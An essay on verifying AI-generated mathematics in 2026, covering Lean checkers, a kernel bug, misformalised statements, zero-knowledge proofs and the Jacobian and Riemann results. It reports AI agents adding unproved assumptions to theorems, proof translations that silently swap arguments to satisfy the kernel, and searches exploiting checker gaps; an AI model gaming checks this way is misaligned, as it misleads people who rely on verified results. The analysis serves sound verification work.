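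This could change if programs learn to pick well. A model that predicts which theorems mathematicians will single out could do much of Fajtlowicz's job, but its predictions might be correct mainly because those theorems resemble past favourites. There would be better evidence that a program can pick well if it chose one statement out of thousands and correctly named an open problem that the statement would help to solve. Yang-Hui He has promoted a similar standard, the Birch test, named after the number theorist Bryan Birch. It requires a machine's discovery to be automatic, interpretable and non-trivial. Murmurations are interpretable and non-trivial, but their discovery was not fully automatic because a student decided what to average.

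## Machine-checked proofs: what is certified and what a person must still read

AI systems now write formal proofs much faster than anyone can read them. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture has about 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for which its AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. Hardly anyone will read those lines, so confidence in them depends on what it means for Lean to accept a file.

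### From a Lean file to a verdict

People write Lean files in a shorthand. A program called the elaborator fills in what the shorthand leaves out, runs the tactics and passes the completed statement and proof to the kernel, which checks whether the proof proves the statement. If it does, two blue check marks appear beside the theorem in the editor. Compiling a project runs these steps on all its files and stores the results.

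The check marks can appear even if part of the proof is missing. Lean lets authors write "sorry" where they have not yet found a proof, and treats the gap as an axiom, a statement it accepts without proof. Theorems that use a lemma with such a gap still get their check marks. Users can find these gaps with a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list should contain no axioms other than Lean's three standard ones. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and one lets a proof treat equivalent objects as equal.

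Lean files can also contain programs that run during compilation, and such a program could store a theorem that the kernel never checked. The tool lean4checker catches this by running the stored proofs through the kernel again. But a hostile program could also corrupt the stored files, or change the notation so that the statement no longer means what it appears to mean. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* therefore recommends a stricter procedure for any proof that may be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed.

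In the stricter procedure, a person writes the statement in a separate file called the challenge. A tool called comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, the tool checks the data with the kernel and, if the user wishes, a second checker. It also confirms that the proof proves the statement in the challenge file. The tool's entry on Reservoir, Lean's package index, describes the settings file where the user lists the permitted axioms.

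According to the Lean Language Reference, even someone who does all this still has to trust Lean's logic, comparator, the sandbox and the person who wrote the challenge, and to trust that no bug affects every checker at once.

### The kernel bug of summer 2026

A small kernel has fewer places for a dangerous mistake, and other people can realistically write their own versions of it. If several versions check the same proof, a false one gets through only by exploiting a mistake in each version. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, counts 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison, in *Riemann con leche* (2026). The Arena's downloadable tests include 140 that a checker should accept and 97 that it should reject.

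On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, which he had produced with the help of AI. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually leads to 1. Kumar's file exploited a bug in Lean's kernel rather than refuting the conjecture.

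Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). To process certain nested data types, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type. If a parameter of the original type did not appear in any of its fields, the auxiliary type omitted it, and the kernel never checked it. An invalid expression in that position could lead to a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks the parameter. Kumar's file bypassed the elaborator by sending the definition directly to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

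The file had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda did check the parameter, but the version used had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept the expression hidden in Kumar's proof. That bug was public and had a fix about a week before anyone reported Lean's. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

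Lawrence Paulson, a long-time developer of the proof assistant Isabelle, is sceptical of independent checkers. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compared storing whole proofs for a second checker to towing a spare car that turns out not to start either. Two days later, de Moura reported that the Lean team, with help from Daniel Selsam at OpenAI, had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find more bugs in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, caught all of them. The team was looking for bugs, so this doesn't quite meet Paulson's challenge, but it does show that a second checker can reject false proofs that the first would accept.

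An invalid proof would rarely pass two checkers by chance if their bugs were unrelated. A search that keeps whatever passes both checkers could find such proofs much more often, just as AlphaEvolve exploited gaps in its scorers. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to.

The developers have responded mainly by proving checkers correct. In October, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduced a command that rechecks a project with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote the proof under Breitner's supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked it. This is somewhat circular, but a bug in the official kernel would matter only if that particular proof depended on it. The compiler that turns con-leche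 into a running program could also be faulty, so Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into a second language with a different compiler. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But the current method of running external checkers does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Marc Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem with blue check marks beside it. The proof exploited a bug in the function that Lean uses to extract pieces of text. The kernel's logic was not at fault, but a person who looked only at the check marks would have been fooled.

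### Buzzard's four questions

On 12 November 2026 Kevin Buzzard, writing on Xena, set out four questions to ask before believing that a piece of Lean code, particularly one written by AI, proves a theorem:

1. Does the formal statement mean the same as the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the proof rely only on the axioms it is supposed to use?
4. Does an independent kernel accept it too?

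Anyone with a large enough computer can settle the last three by running programs. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Only someone who understands the mathematics can answer the question about the statement. A misformalisation is a formal statement that does not say what the informal theorem says. Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Here is his faulty version, slightly adapted:

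```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n a b c : ℕ, 2 < n → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

This statement is false, although it looks right and compiles. Lean accepts any well-formed statement as a statement, whether or not it is true. ℕ, Lean's collection of natural numbers, includes 0, so a, b and c can all be 0, and with n = 3 this gives 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Excluding that case would not be enough, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The author has to require that a and b are both positive, which makes c positive as well.

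Anyone trying to prove the statement would discover this mistake. As with Axiom's definitions, a mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author requires positive numbers but accidentally adds the condition c < a. The statement is then trivially true, because aⁿ alone is larger than cⁿ. The code would compile, the list of axioms would contain nothing unusual, and every independent kernel would accept the proof. These checks can also miss an unproved assumption that an AI agent adds to a theorem, as Axiom's agents did. If the agent writes the assumption as one of the theorem's conditions, it is part of the statement and does not appear in the list of axioms.

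The formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line because Lean's mathematical library, mathlib, already contains everything the statement refers to. By contrast, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond mathlib.

*The Footprint Moved*, published by the small website Artificial Wasteland, applies Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind the site's own pages. Six kernels accepted all 26, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. This was the site's most common problem, and no kernel can detect it. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in the others had acquired a harmless extra axiom. In at least one case, this happened because the new version used a different proof of a routine fact about equality, one that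 relies on the axiom of choice.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers that its models had produced, after an average of three hours' work on each result. Buzzard says around 45% came with Lean code, which would be about 325 papers, but he also refers to 290 theorems with code, which would be 40%. He does not explain the difference.

For around 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252 papers, or 35% of the release, whose code at least states it. OpenAI never claimed that the code always did so, and Buzzard suspects that the company released the papers before some of the formal proofs were complete. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, not the conjecture, though Buzzard considers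 the corollary impressive in itself.

OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the formally checked papers are more reliable. Three retractions among the 432 papers without code is a rate that would predict about two among the 290 with code, so finding none there could easily be chance, especially if the same mistake caused all three retractions. The reason to expect fewer errors in the checked papers is the checking itself, but nobody has yet asked Buzzard's questions about many of them, though he has no particular reason to think that any would fail.

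### Two different proofs of one Navier–Stokes theorem

Even when the formal statement is right, the formal proof may not follow the written one. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a flow with an outside force acting on it can "blow up", or stop being smooth, after a finite time. It published a paper and a proof in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026) and found that they differ.

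An AI that translates a proof into Lean may replace a faulty argument with a correct one. In one test, a chatbot was given a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and was asked to write that argument in Lean. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the chatbot used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean therefore accepted a proof that the user had not supplied. An AI that keeps revising its translation until Lean's kernel accepts it has a strong incentive to make such replacements, because the kernel checks only whether the theorem follows.

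One difference between the paper's Navier–Stokes proof and the Lean code concerns a function F that repeats in two directions. The proof has to undo a derivative of F along a fixed slanted direction and bound the first m derivatives of the result. The paper gets this bound from m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5.

Both arguments break F into waves. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its waves falls at least as fast as 1/kᵐ⁺⁴, where k is the frequency. Undoing the slanted derivative can multiply this by k, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by kᵐ, which leaves 1/k³. In two dimensions, the sum over all frequencies is finite if the power is greater than 2, so m + 4 derivatives are enough. The Lean code uses a fourth power, which requires one more derivative. The paper's sharper bound therefore looks correct, but the Lean code doesn't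 prove it.

The two proofs also bound a term involving pressure by different arguments and get different bounds. Bastounis and colleagues complain that people may take the Lean code as a guarantee of the paper. They accept that the code shows the theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. But a mathematician who wants to understand why the theorem is true will read the paper, and the kernel has not checked the argument there.

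They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing in every case. Their own comparison of the two proofs was slow and delicate, but it found specific differences.

People can also disagree about whether a correctly formalised theorem answers the question they cared about, and a proof checker could not settle that dispute. According to Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, OpenAI's proof appears to be eligible for the million-dollar Millennium Prize only through "a controversial loophole".

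### Knowledge or an appeal to authority?

A mathematician who accepts a result because Lean has checked the proof has not followed the proof herself, and if an AI wrote it, she can't follow how the AI found it either. Philosophers call the AI's process opaque because a person cannot follow or inspect the steps that matter. In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey argue that she can still know the theorem a priori. Tymoczko had denied that mathematicians could know the four colour theorem in this way.

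Duede and Davey start from Burge's view that people may trust a rational source, such as memory, unless they have a reason to doubt it. They extend this to a program that carries out a mathematician's own method of reasoning, if she understands both the method and how the code implements it. A neural network does not qualify. If one has learned to recognise graphs that can be coloured with four colours, and has never failed a test, its answer about a new graph is good evidence. But nobody can say how it reached the answer, so the mathematician has to rely on its record, as she would with a thermometer.

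If an opaque system produces a proof and a transparent program checks it, how the system found the proof no longer matters. The checker does what a careful person would do, only faster and without fatigue, so a mathematician can have a priori knowledge of a theorem whose proof is too long for any person to check.

This argument successfully separates trust in the checker from trust in the AI, but it is less clear whether the resulting knowledge is a priori. In July 2026 people had an excellent reason to doubt Lean's kernel, so even on Burge's view they needed evidence that it was reliable. Bug fixes and second checkers reduced that doubt, but they are empirical evidence about how programs behave. The proof that con-leche is consistent replaces some of this evidence with mathematics, but not the evidence about compilers and hardware. Few mathematicians have read a kernel, so for most of them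 the checker is transparent only in the sense that someone else understands it.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes that dependence his main objection in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). He believes results that have passed Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he does not know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. By this standard, hardly anyone knows that the classification of finite simple groups is true, though mathematicians cite it all the time. Friedman and the two philosophers disagree partly about what should count as knowing.

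Friedman has a better argument about what doubting does for the doubter. He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic, and on the mathematician David Bessis, who asks the reader to imagine a straight line that crosses a circle at three points. Trying and failing to picture it convinces the reader that a line can cross a circle at most twice, and also improves her sense of how lines and circles behave. Lean can take over the sceptic's role, but if an AI is also the prover, no person gains anything from the exchange.

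Hales cares most about mathematics being consistent and reliable, and his assessment of Lean gives readers better grounds for trusting it than authority alone. Lean's logic is a form of type theory, which prevents paradoxes by treating the expressions that cause them as errors of grammar. In 1997 Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into a closely related type theory, and how to translate that type theory back into set theory with extra assumptions about very large infinite sets. Mathematicians who trust set theory therefore have good reason to trust Lean's logic. They still need independent checkers to guard against programming mistakes, such as the one in the summer of 2026.

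A person can rely on a certificate without understanding any of the proof, but she has to understand the theorem's statement, including its definitions, and have reason to trust the checker. Otherwise she knows only that a program accepted a file. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is one line, compared with 13 million lines of proof. To understand the statement of the classification of finite simple groups, she would have to read thousands of lines of definitions.

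## Proofs that convince without explaining: zero-knowledge and spot-checked proofs

Someone who relies on Lean could in principle read the proof, however long it is. Since the 1980s computer scientists have designed ways to convince a person that a statement is true while hiding the proof from her, or while she reads only a tiny part of it. They have also worked out precisely how little she learns.

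### Interactive proofs

A proof usually reveals more than the truth of its theorem. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, first presented in 1985, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) give the example of a network with a round trip that visits every point once. The obvious way to prove that such a trip exists is to show it, but then the reader also learns the route. To study how much knowledge a proof must convey, they replaced the written proof with a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier has limited time and can toss coins. An honest prover almost always convinces the verifier of a true statement, and no prover has more than a negligible chance of convincing her of a false one.

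*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, describes an interactive proof that two graphs are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles are different in this sense, although both have six points, each joined to two others. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the graphs, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the graphs are different, a prover who can tell them apart always answers correctly. If they were the same apart from their labels, the shuffled copy would be equally likely to have come from either one, so any prover would be wrong half the time and would have less than one chance in a million of getting 20 answers right in a row.

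The verifier can see for herself that a hexagon is not two triangles, but large graphs can be much harder to tell apart. Goldreich and his co-authors knew of no short certificate that works for every pair of different graphs. The verifier doesn't need one, because the prover's success is the evidence, however he achieves it. The prover could be a neural network that nobody can interpret. Duede and Davey would trust such a network only on its record, but its record doesn't matter here, because no network could keep answering correctly if the graphs were the same.

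### A secret colouring

The best-known zero-knowledge proof, also from Goldreich and his co-authors, is about colouring a graph so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Four colours are enough for any map, but three sometimes are not, and for a large graph it can be very hard to find out. Suppose the prover has a valid colouring in red, green and blue and wants to convince the verifier of this without revealing it. They repeat these steps:

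1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, for example by changing red to blue, blue to green and green to red. He writes each point's new colour on a slip and locks it in a box marked with that point.
2. The verifier picks a line at random.
3. The prover gives her the keys to the boxes at its two ends.
4. She opens them and checks that they contain two different colours out of the three.

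If the graph has no valid colouring, at least one line must fail the test, whatever the prover put in the boxes. With m lines, the verifier picks a bad one with probability at least 1/m, so a cheating prover survives k rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. For 100 lines and 1,000 rounds, that is about 0.00004. The original protocol uses m² rounds, or 10,000 for this graph, which reduces the bound to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. These figures limit how often a cheating prover would get through, and are not the probability that the claim is false.

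In each round she sees two different colours, and all six possible ordered pairs are equally likely because the prover has just shuffled the colours. If he didn't reshuffle them every round, she could open one line after another and copy out the whole colouring. The protocol is simple, and *A quick look at zero-knowledge proofs* (Bernstein and Gregory, 2026) mentions a 30-line implementation.

Three-colouring is NP-complete, which means that a computer can translate any problem with quickly checkable solutions into a question about colouring some graph. One such problem is whether a theorem has a formal proof of at most a given length. A mathematician could therefore turn her formal proof into a coloured graph and convince a rival that she has a proof, while disclosing only an upper limit on its length. Blum's *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (1986) describes proofs of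 this kind.

### Why the verifier learns nothing more

The verifier might try to learn more by choosing her lines strategically instead of at random. The definition of zero-knowledge therefore covers every efficient strategy she might follow. For each one, there must be a program, called a simulator, that can produce records of the session without the prover. When the claim is true, these records must be indistinguishable from real ones by any efficient test.

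For the colouring protocol, the simulator guesses which line the verifier will pick. It puts two different random colours in the boxes at the ends of that line and meaningless slips in all the others, then runs the verifier's strategy to see which line she asks for. If the guess was right, the simulator records the round; otherwise it rewinds the strategy to the start of the round and tries again. Each round takes about as many attempts as the graph has lines, so a session of 1,000 rounds on a graph with 100 lines takes about 100,000 attempts. The finished record shows 1,000 successful checks, although nobody had a colouring. A real prover can't cheat like this because the verifier won't let him take back a failed round.

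This means that a verifier who was convinced by a zero-knowledge proof can't convince anyone else by showing them a record of the session, since she could have forged it. By contrast, anyone who is shown Cole's factors can check them by multiplying.

The definition also rules out proofs that are safe only with an honest verifier. In the test with two graphs, an honest verifier already knows the answer to each question, but a dishonest one could send a third graph and learn which of the two it matches. Goldreich and colleagues prevent this by making the verifier first show that she already knows the answer.

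All this depends on the locked boxes, which the prover replaces with commitments on a computer. He encrypts each colour together with a random number, and later opens the commitment by revealing both, so that the verifier can check them by repeating the encryption. A commitment has to hide the colour and stop the prover from changing it. In this version he can't change it, because each encrypted message has only one possible decryption, but the colour stays hidden only from a verifier with limited computing power. This kind of commitment requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP. Gilles Brassard and others designed protocols called arguments, which have the opposite weakness. The verifier learns nothing extra however powerful her computer is, but a prover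 with enough computing power could cheat.

### Checking a proof by reading a few bits

The colouring protocol needs many rounds because a false claim may fail in only one place. Long written proofs have the same problem. If one line in a million is wrong, someone who reads ten random lines will almost certainly miss it.

The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which computer scientists proved in the early 1990s, states that a computer can rewrite any formal proof so that a verifier has to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. If the claim is false, the verifier will detect this with at least some fixed probability, such as one half, whatever text the prover supplies. Twenty independent checks, each with a one-half chance of catching a false claim, would all miss it less than once in a million times.

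The rewriting spreads any error across the whole text. Suppose part of a proof consists of 100 numbers. Modulo a prime such as 10,007, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 99 takes these values at the points 1 to 100. The prover writes out its values at 10,000 points. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 99 points, so changing one of the 100 numbers changes at least 9,901 of the 10,000 values. The harder part of the theorem is checking, from a few bits, that the text has this form and that the steps it encodes are valid.

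Irit Dinur later found a proof that starts from a problem much like three-colouring. If the claim is false, an attempted solution may at first break only one of the m constraints. Her construction repeatedly increases the share of broken constraints until every attempted solution breaks at least a fixed share, regardless of the original problem's size.

The rewritten proof is longer than the original. With the first methods, its length could grow as a power of the original length, n. Dinur's method multiplies n only by a power of log n. Bafna, Minzer and Vyas (2024), in *Quasi-Linear Size PCPs with Small Soundness from HDX*, kept the growth this low for a verifier who reads only two symbols and whose probability of accepting a false claim can be fixed as low as one likes. The symbols may come from a large alphabet.

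A "constant" number of bits can still be enormous. *Zero Knowledge for Free up to Linear Query Bounds* (Park and Fan, 2026) uses Dinur's method to construct spot-checked proofs that are also zero-knowledge, as long as the verifier reads no more than a set number of bits. The honest verifier has to read at least 10¹³ bits, or more than a terabyte, so checking the original proof from beginning to end would be quicker for all but the largest proofs, such as the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples. The prover also needs a complete formal proof to start from, and the rewritten version is useless to a human reader.

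### What the verifier understands

These results show that a person can have excellent grounds for believing a theorem without any idea why it is true. For zero-knowledge proofs, this can almost be proved. If understanding is an ability, then a verifier who understood the colouring better after the session could do something new, such as colour part of the graph. But anything she can work out after the session, she could have worked out as soon as she believed the claim, by running the simulator and studying its records. If understanding means grasping a connection, she still gains no understanding, because the prover never shows her a connection.

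The verifier does have to understand the claim and why a cheat would probably fail. She can calculate her risk of being fooled, while a mathematician who reads a long proof can't calculate the risk of missing a mistake. This weakens the objection that the verifier has only strong evidence and not a proof.

Benjamin Friedman complains that Lean involves an appeal to authority and brings no gain in understanding. Only the second complaint applies to the colouring protocol. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the verifier doesn't have to trust the prover, or even know what program he is running, as long as she trusts her own coin tosses. But she still doesn't learn why the theorem is true.

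### Proofs of knowledge

The prover may understand his solution, but the protocol would hide that understanding. Some protocols prove that he has a solution, rather than just that one exists. Lucas had already shown that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is composite, and Cole later found its factors. A protocol that could show that someone knows the factors without revealing them is a zero-knowledge proof of knowledge.

The data that the prover holds, such as a pair of factors or a colouring, is called a witness. Computer scientists say he knows a witness if another program, the extractor, could compute it by running his program. In the colouring protocol, the extractor runs the prover until he has locked his boxes, then tests him on one line. It rewinds him to the moment after he locked them and tests him on another, until it has tried every line. If he can answer for all of them, the opened boxes contain a valid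 colouring. If he would fail on even one of 100 lines, an honest verifier would have at least a 1% chance of catching him in that round. A prover who reliably survives 1,000 rounds must therefore have a colouring that the extractor could recover. The verifier can't recover it because she can't rewind him.

Google used zero-knowledge proofs in March 2026 to announce a result in quantum computing. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a quantum computer could break the cryptography behind Bitcoin with fewer than half a million physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than in earlier estimates. Google withheld the circuits so that attackers could not use them, and instead published proofs that it had circuits for adding points on the relevant elliptic curve. One of these circuits uses at most 1,175 logical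 (error-corrected) qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, a resource-intensive kind of operation. The full attack needs 28 such additions, and its total resource estimate comes from a standard calculation that the zero-knowledge proofs do not cover.

Google's program tested each secret circuit on 9,024 inputs. A circuit that was wrong on more than 1% of inputs would pass with probability at most 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 2⁻¹³⁰. There was no verifier to choose the inputs, so the program derived them from the circuit itself. Anyone who altered the circuit to suit the tests would therefore also change the tests. A cryptographic proof a few hundred bytes long then confirmed that the program had run and accepted the circuit. This proof relies on elliptic curves, so a large enough quantum computer could forge it.

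Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits forged one without a quantum computer. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how he obtained a valid proof that his circuit used no Toffoli gates. It actually used almost six million, but he had given them invalid codes, so the program did not count them. He also exploited a missing check to erase qubits in a way that no quantum circuit could. Google fixed the program, and the company's scientific claims were unaffected. The cryptography correctly proved that the program had accepted Ryan's circuit, but the program did not check quite what people thought it did, a weakness shared by misformalised theorems in Lean.

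Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, writes that André Schrottenloher matched the secret circuits about two months later by combining ideas from the Google team's earlier published papers. Craig Gidney, who had found the hidden improvement, points out that just knowing a solution exists can help people find it. Zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent this, because they reveal that the claim is true, which can help a researcher decide what to work on. But Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, objects that other scientists can't use a method that its owners keep secret.

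Similar proofs could certify which AI model produced an answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a system meant to let users detect whether somebody has substituted a different model. Such a proof would not show that the answer is correct or why the model gave it.

### Does holding a witness amount to understanding?

Gidney can presumably explain why his circuits work, but the zero-knowledge proof is not evidence that he can. A thief who copied the file could have produced an equally good proof. Someone who had stolen Cole's notes could have proved that he had the factors, and so could a program that had found them by tossing coins. A company could prove that it had a formal proof of 13 million lines even if none of its staff had read it. The extractor shows that the prover possesses the witness, which doesn't require understanding it.

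The verifier would have to change the problem to test the prover's understanding. Suppose she adds a line between two points that have the same colour in his solution. If he has only a list of colours, he must start searching again, but if he knows how the graph is built, he may see at once which points to recolour. Even if he answers quickly, she would need to rule out a very fast search.

Sixteenth-century mathematicians ran similar tests. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, Aaronson compares Google's announcement to their duels, in which they proved that they could solve a certain type of equation by solving examples set by their rivals. A rival could check each answer by substituting it into the equation, without learning the method. Because the rivals chose the equations, a contestant needed a method that worked on new cases, not just a few memorised solutions.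 Success was therefore better evidence of understanding than a single witness, though the contestant could still have been applying a formula by rote.

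## Two AI results of 2026: the Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann hypothesis

In 2026 AI settled two famous mathematical problems, and one solution is much easier to check than the other. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture consists of three formulas, which a patient student can check by hand. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, and only programs have checked all of it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced both results after working with the company's AI model Claude.

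### A counterexample in three formulas

A polynomial map sends each point to a new point whose coordinates are polynomials in the old ones. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. A map's Jacobian determinant is a combination of its derivatives that measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is invertible near that point. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that if the determinant of a polynomial map on the complex numbers is never zero, it must be constant. The Jacobian conjecture states that every polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant has a polynomial inverse, so a polynomial map that is invertible near every point would be invertible as a whole.

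With one variable this is easy to prove, because only straight lines have a constant derivative. It fails for functions that aren't polynomials. The derivative of eˣ, for example, is never zero, but e⁰ and e^(2πi) both equal 1. For polynomials in two or more variables the question had been open since 1939.

On 19 July 2026 Alpöge posted a map of three variables on the social network X. *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) prints its three coordinates:

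f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0).

The collision is easy to check by hand. At the second point xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. Then f₁ is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, f₂ is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and f₃ is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. The determinant takes longer by hand because it involves nine derivatives, but computer algebra expands it in seconds. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed both the collision and the determinant in the proof assistant Isabelle on 20 July, and other people confirmed them in Lean the same day. Adding variables that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample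 in every higher dimension, but the two-variable case is still open.

Little is known about how Claude arrived at the formulas. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Alpöge thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for suggesting the problem, and his "other close friend fable", the model Claude Fable 5, for working on it during the football World Cup final. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, quotes Mathew as saying that people could check the result, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

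### Why the counterexample works

There is a story, and it is about cubic equations. Write u for 1 + xy and r for x/u. If the map sends (x, y, z) to (a, b, c), a few lines of algebra show that r is a root of

2ar³ − br² + 2r − c = 0

Knowing a, b, c and r is also enough to recover the starting point. First y = b − 3ar, then u = 1/(1 − ry) and x = ru, and the formula for f₁ gives z. Each non-repeated root of the cubic therefore gives exactly one starting point, and most cubics have three such roots. For the target (−1/4, 0, 0), the equation is −r³/2 + 2r = 0, whose roots 0, −2 and 2 give the three colliding points in the order listed above. As *Counterexample Machines* explains, the map takes a cubic with one root marked and discards the mark.

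A map like this would normally have a zero determinant wherever two roots merge, because two starting points would merge there too. Here, u equals 2 divided by the derivative of the cubic at r. As two roots approach each other, that derivative approaches zero, so u grows without limit and the starting points go to infinity instead of meeting.

The same substitution gives the determinant without computing nine partial derivatives. Replacing x with r multiplies small volumes by 1/u², and replacing z with a multiplies them by u³. Replacing y with b, which is y + 3ar, leaves them unchanged. Replacing r with c multiplies them by the derivative of the cubic, 2/u. The powers of u cancel, leaving 2. Listing the results as (a, b, c) instead of (c, b, a) reverses the sign, so the determinant is −2.

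Andy Jiang gave an explanation of this kind, in terms of projective geometry, one day after Alpöge's post. According to *Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line* (2026), Jiang also found it using AI. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) reports that Gallagher published an infinite family of counterexamples on 20 July, and that Speyer explained the original one on 23 July as a map that sweeps out the tangent lines of a plane curve. Gao then used the construction, with some help from Claude, to build maps in which a typical point has as many starting points as one likes.

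In September, *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) described a route that a person could have taken to the counterexample. It starts from the polynomial x + x²y, uses x + x²y + x³z as a trial third coordinate, and arrives at Alpöge's map except for the scale of the coordinates. This doesn't show that the map was easy to find, since the paper's author already knew that a counterexample existed.

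So if anyone had this result without understanding it, that lasted about a day. Jiang's comment appeared the day Lean and Isabelle confirmed the counterexample, before *Fortune* published Mathew's complaint. It is less clear whether anyone understood the map on 19 July. Claude may have started from cubics or reached the formulas some other way, and checking the formulas doesn't show which.

### The release of the Riemann proof

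Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg in July that language models could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because they tend to fill gaps with plausible padding. Four months later, Alpöge released a proof far longer than 150 pages.

For s greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians extend it to every complex number except 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that if the function is zero at s, then s either is a negative even number or has real part 1/2.

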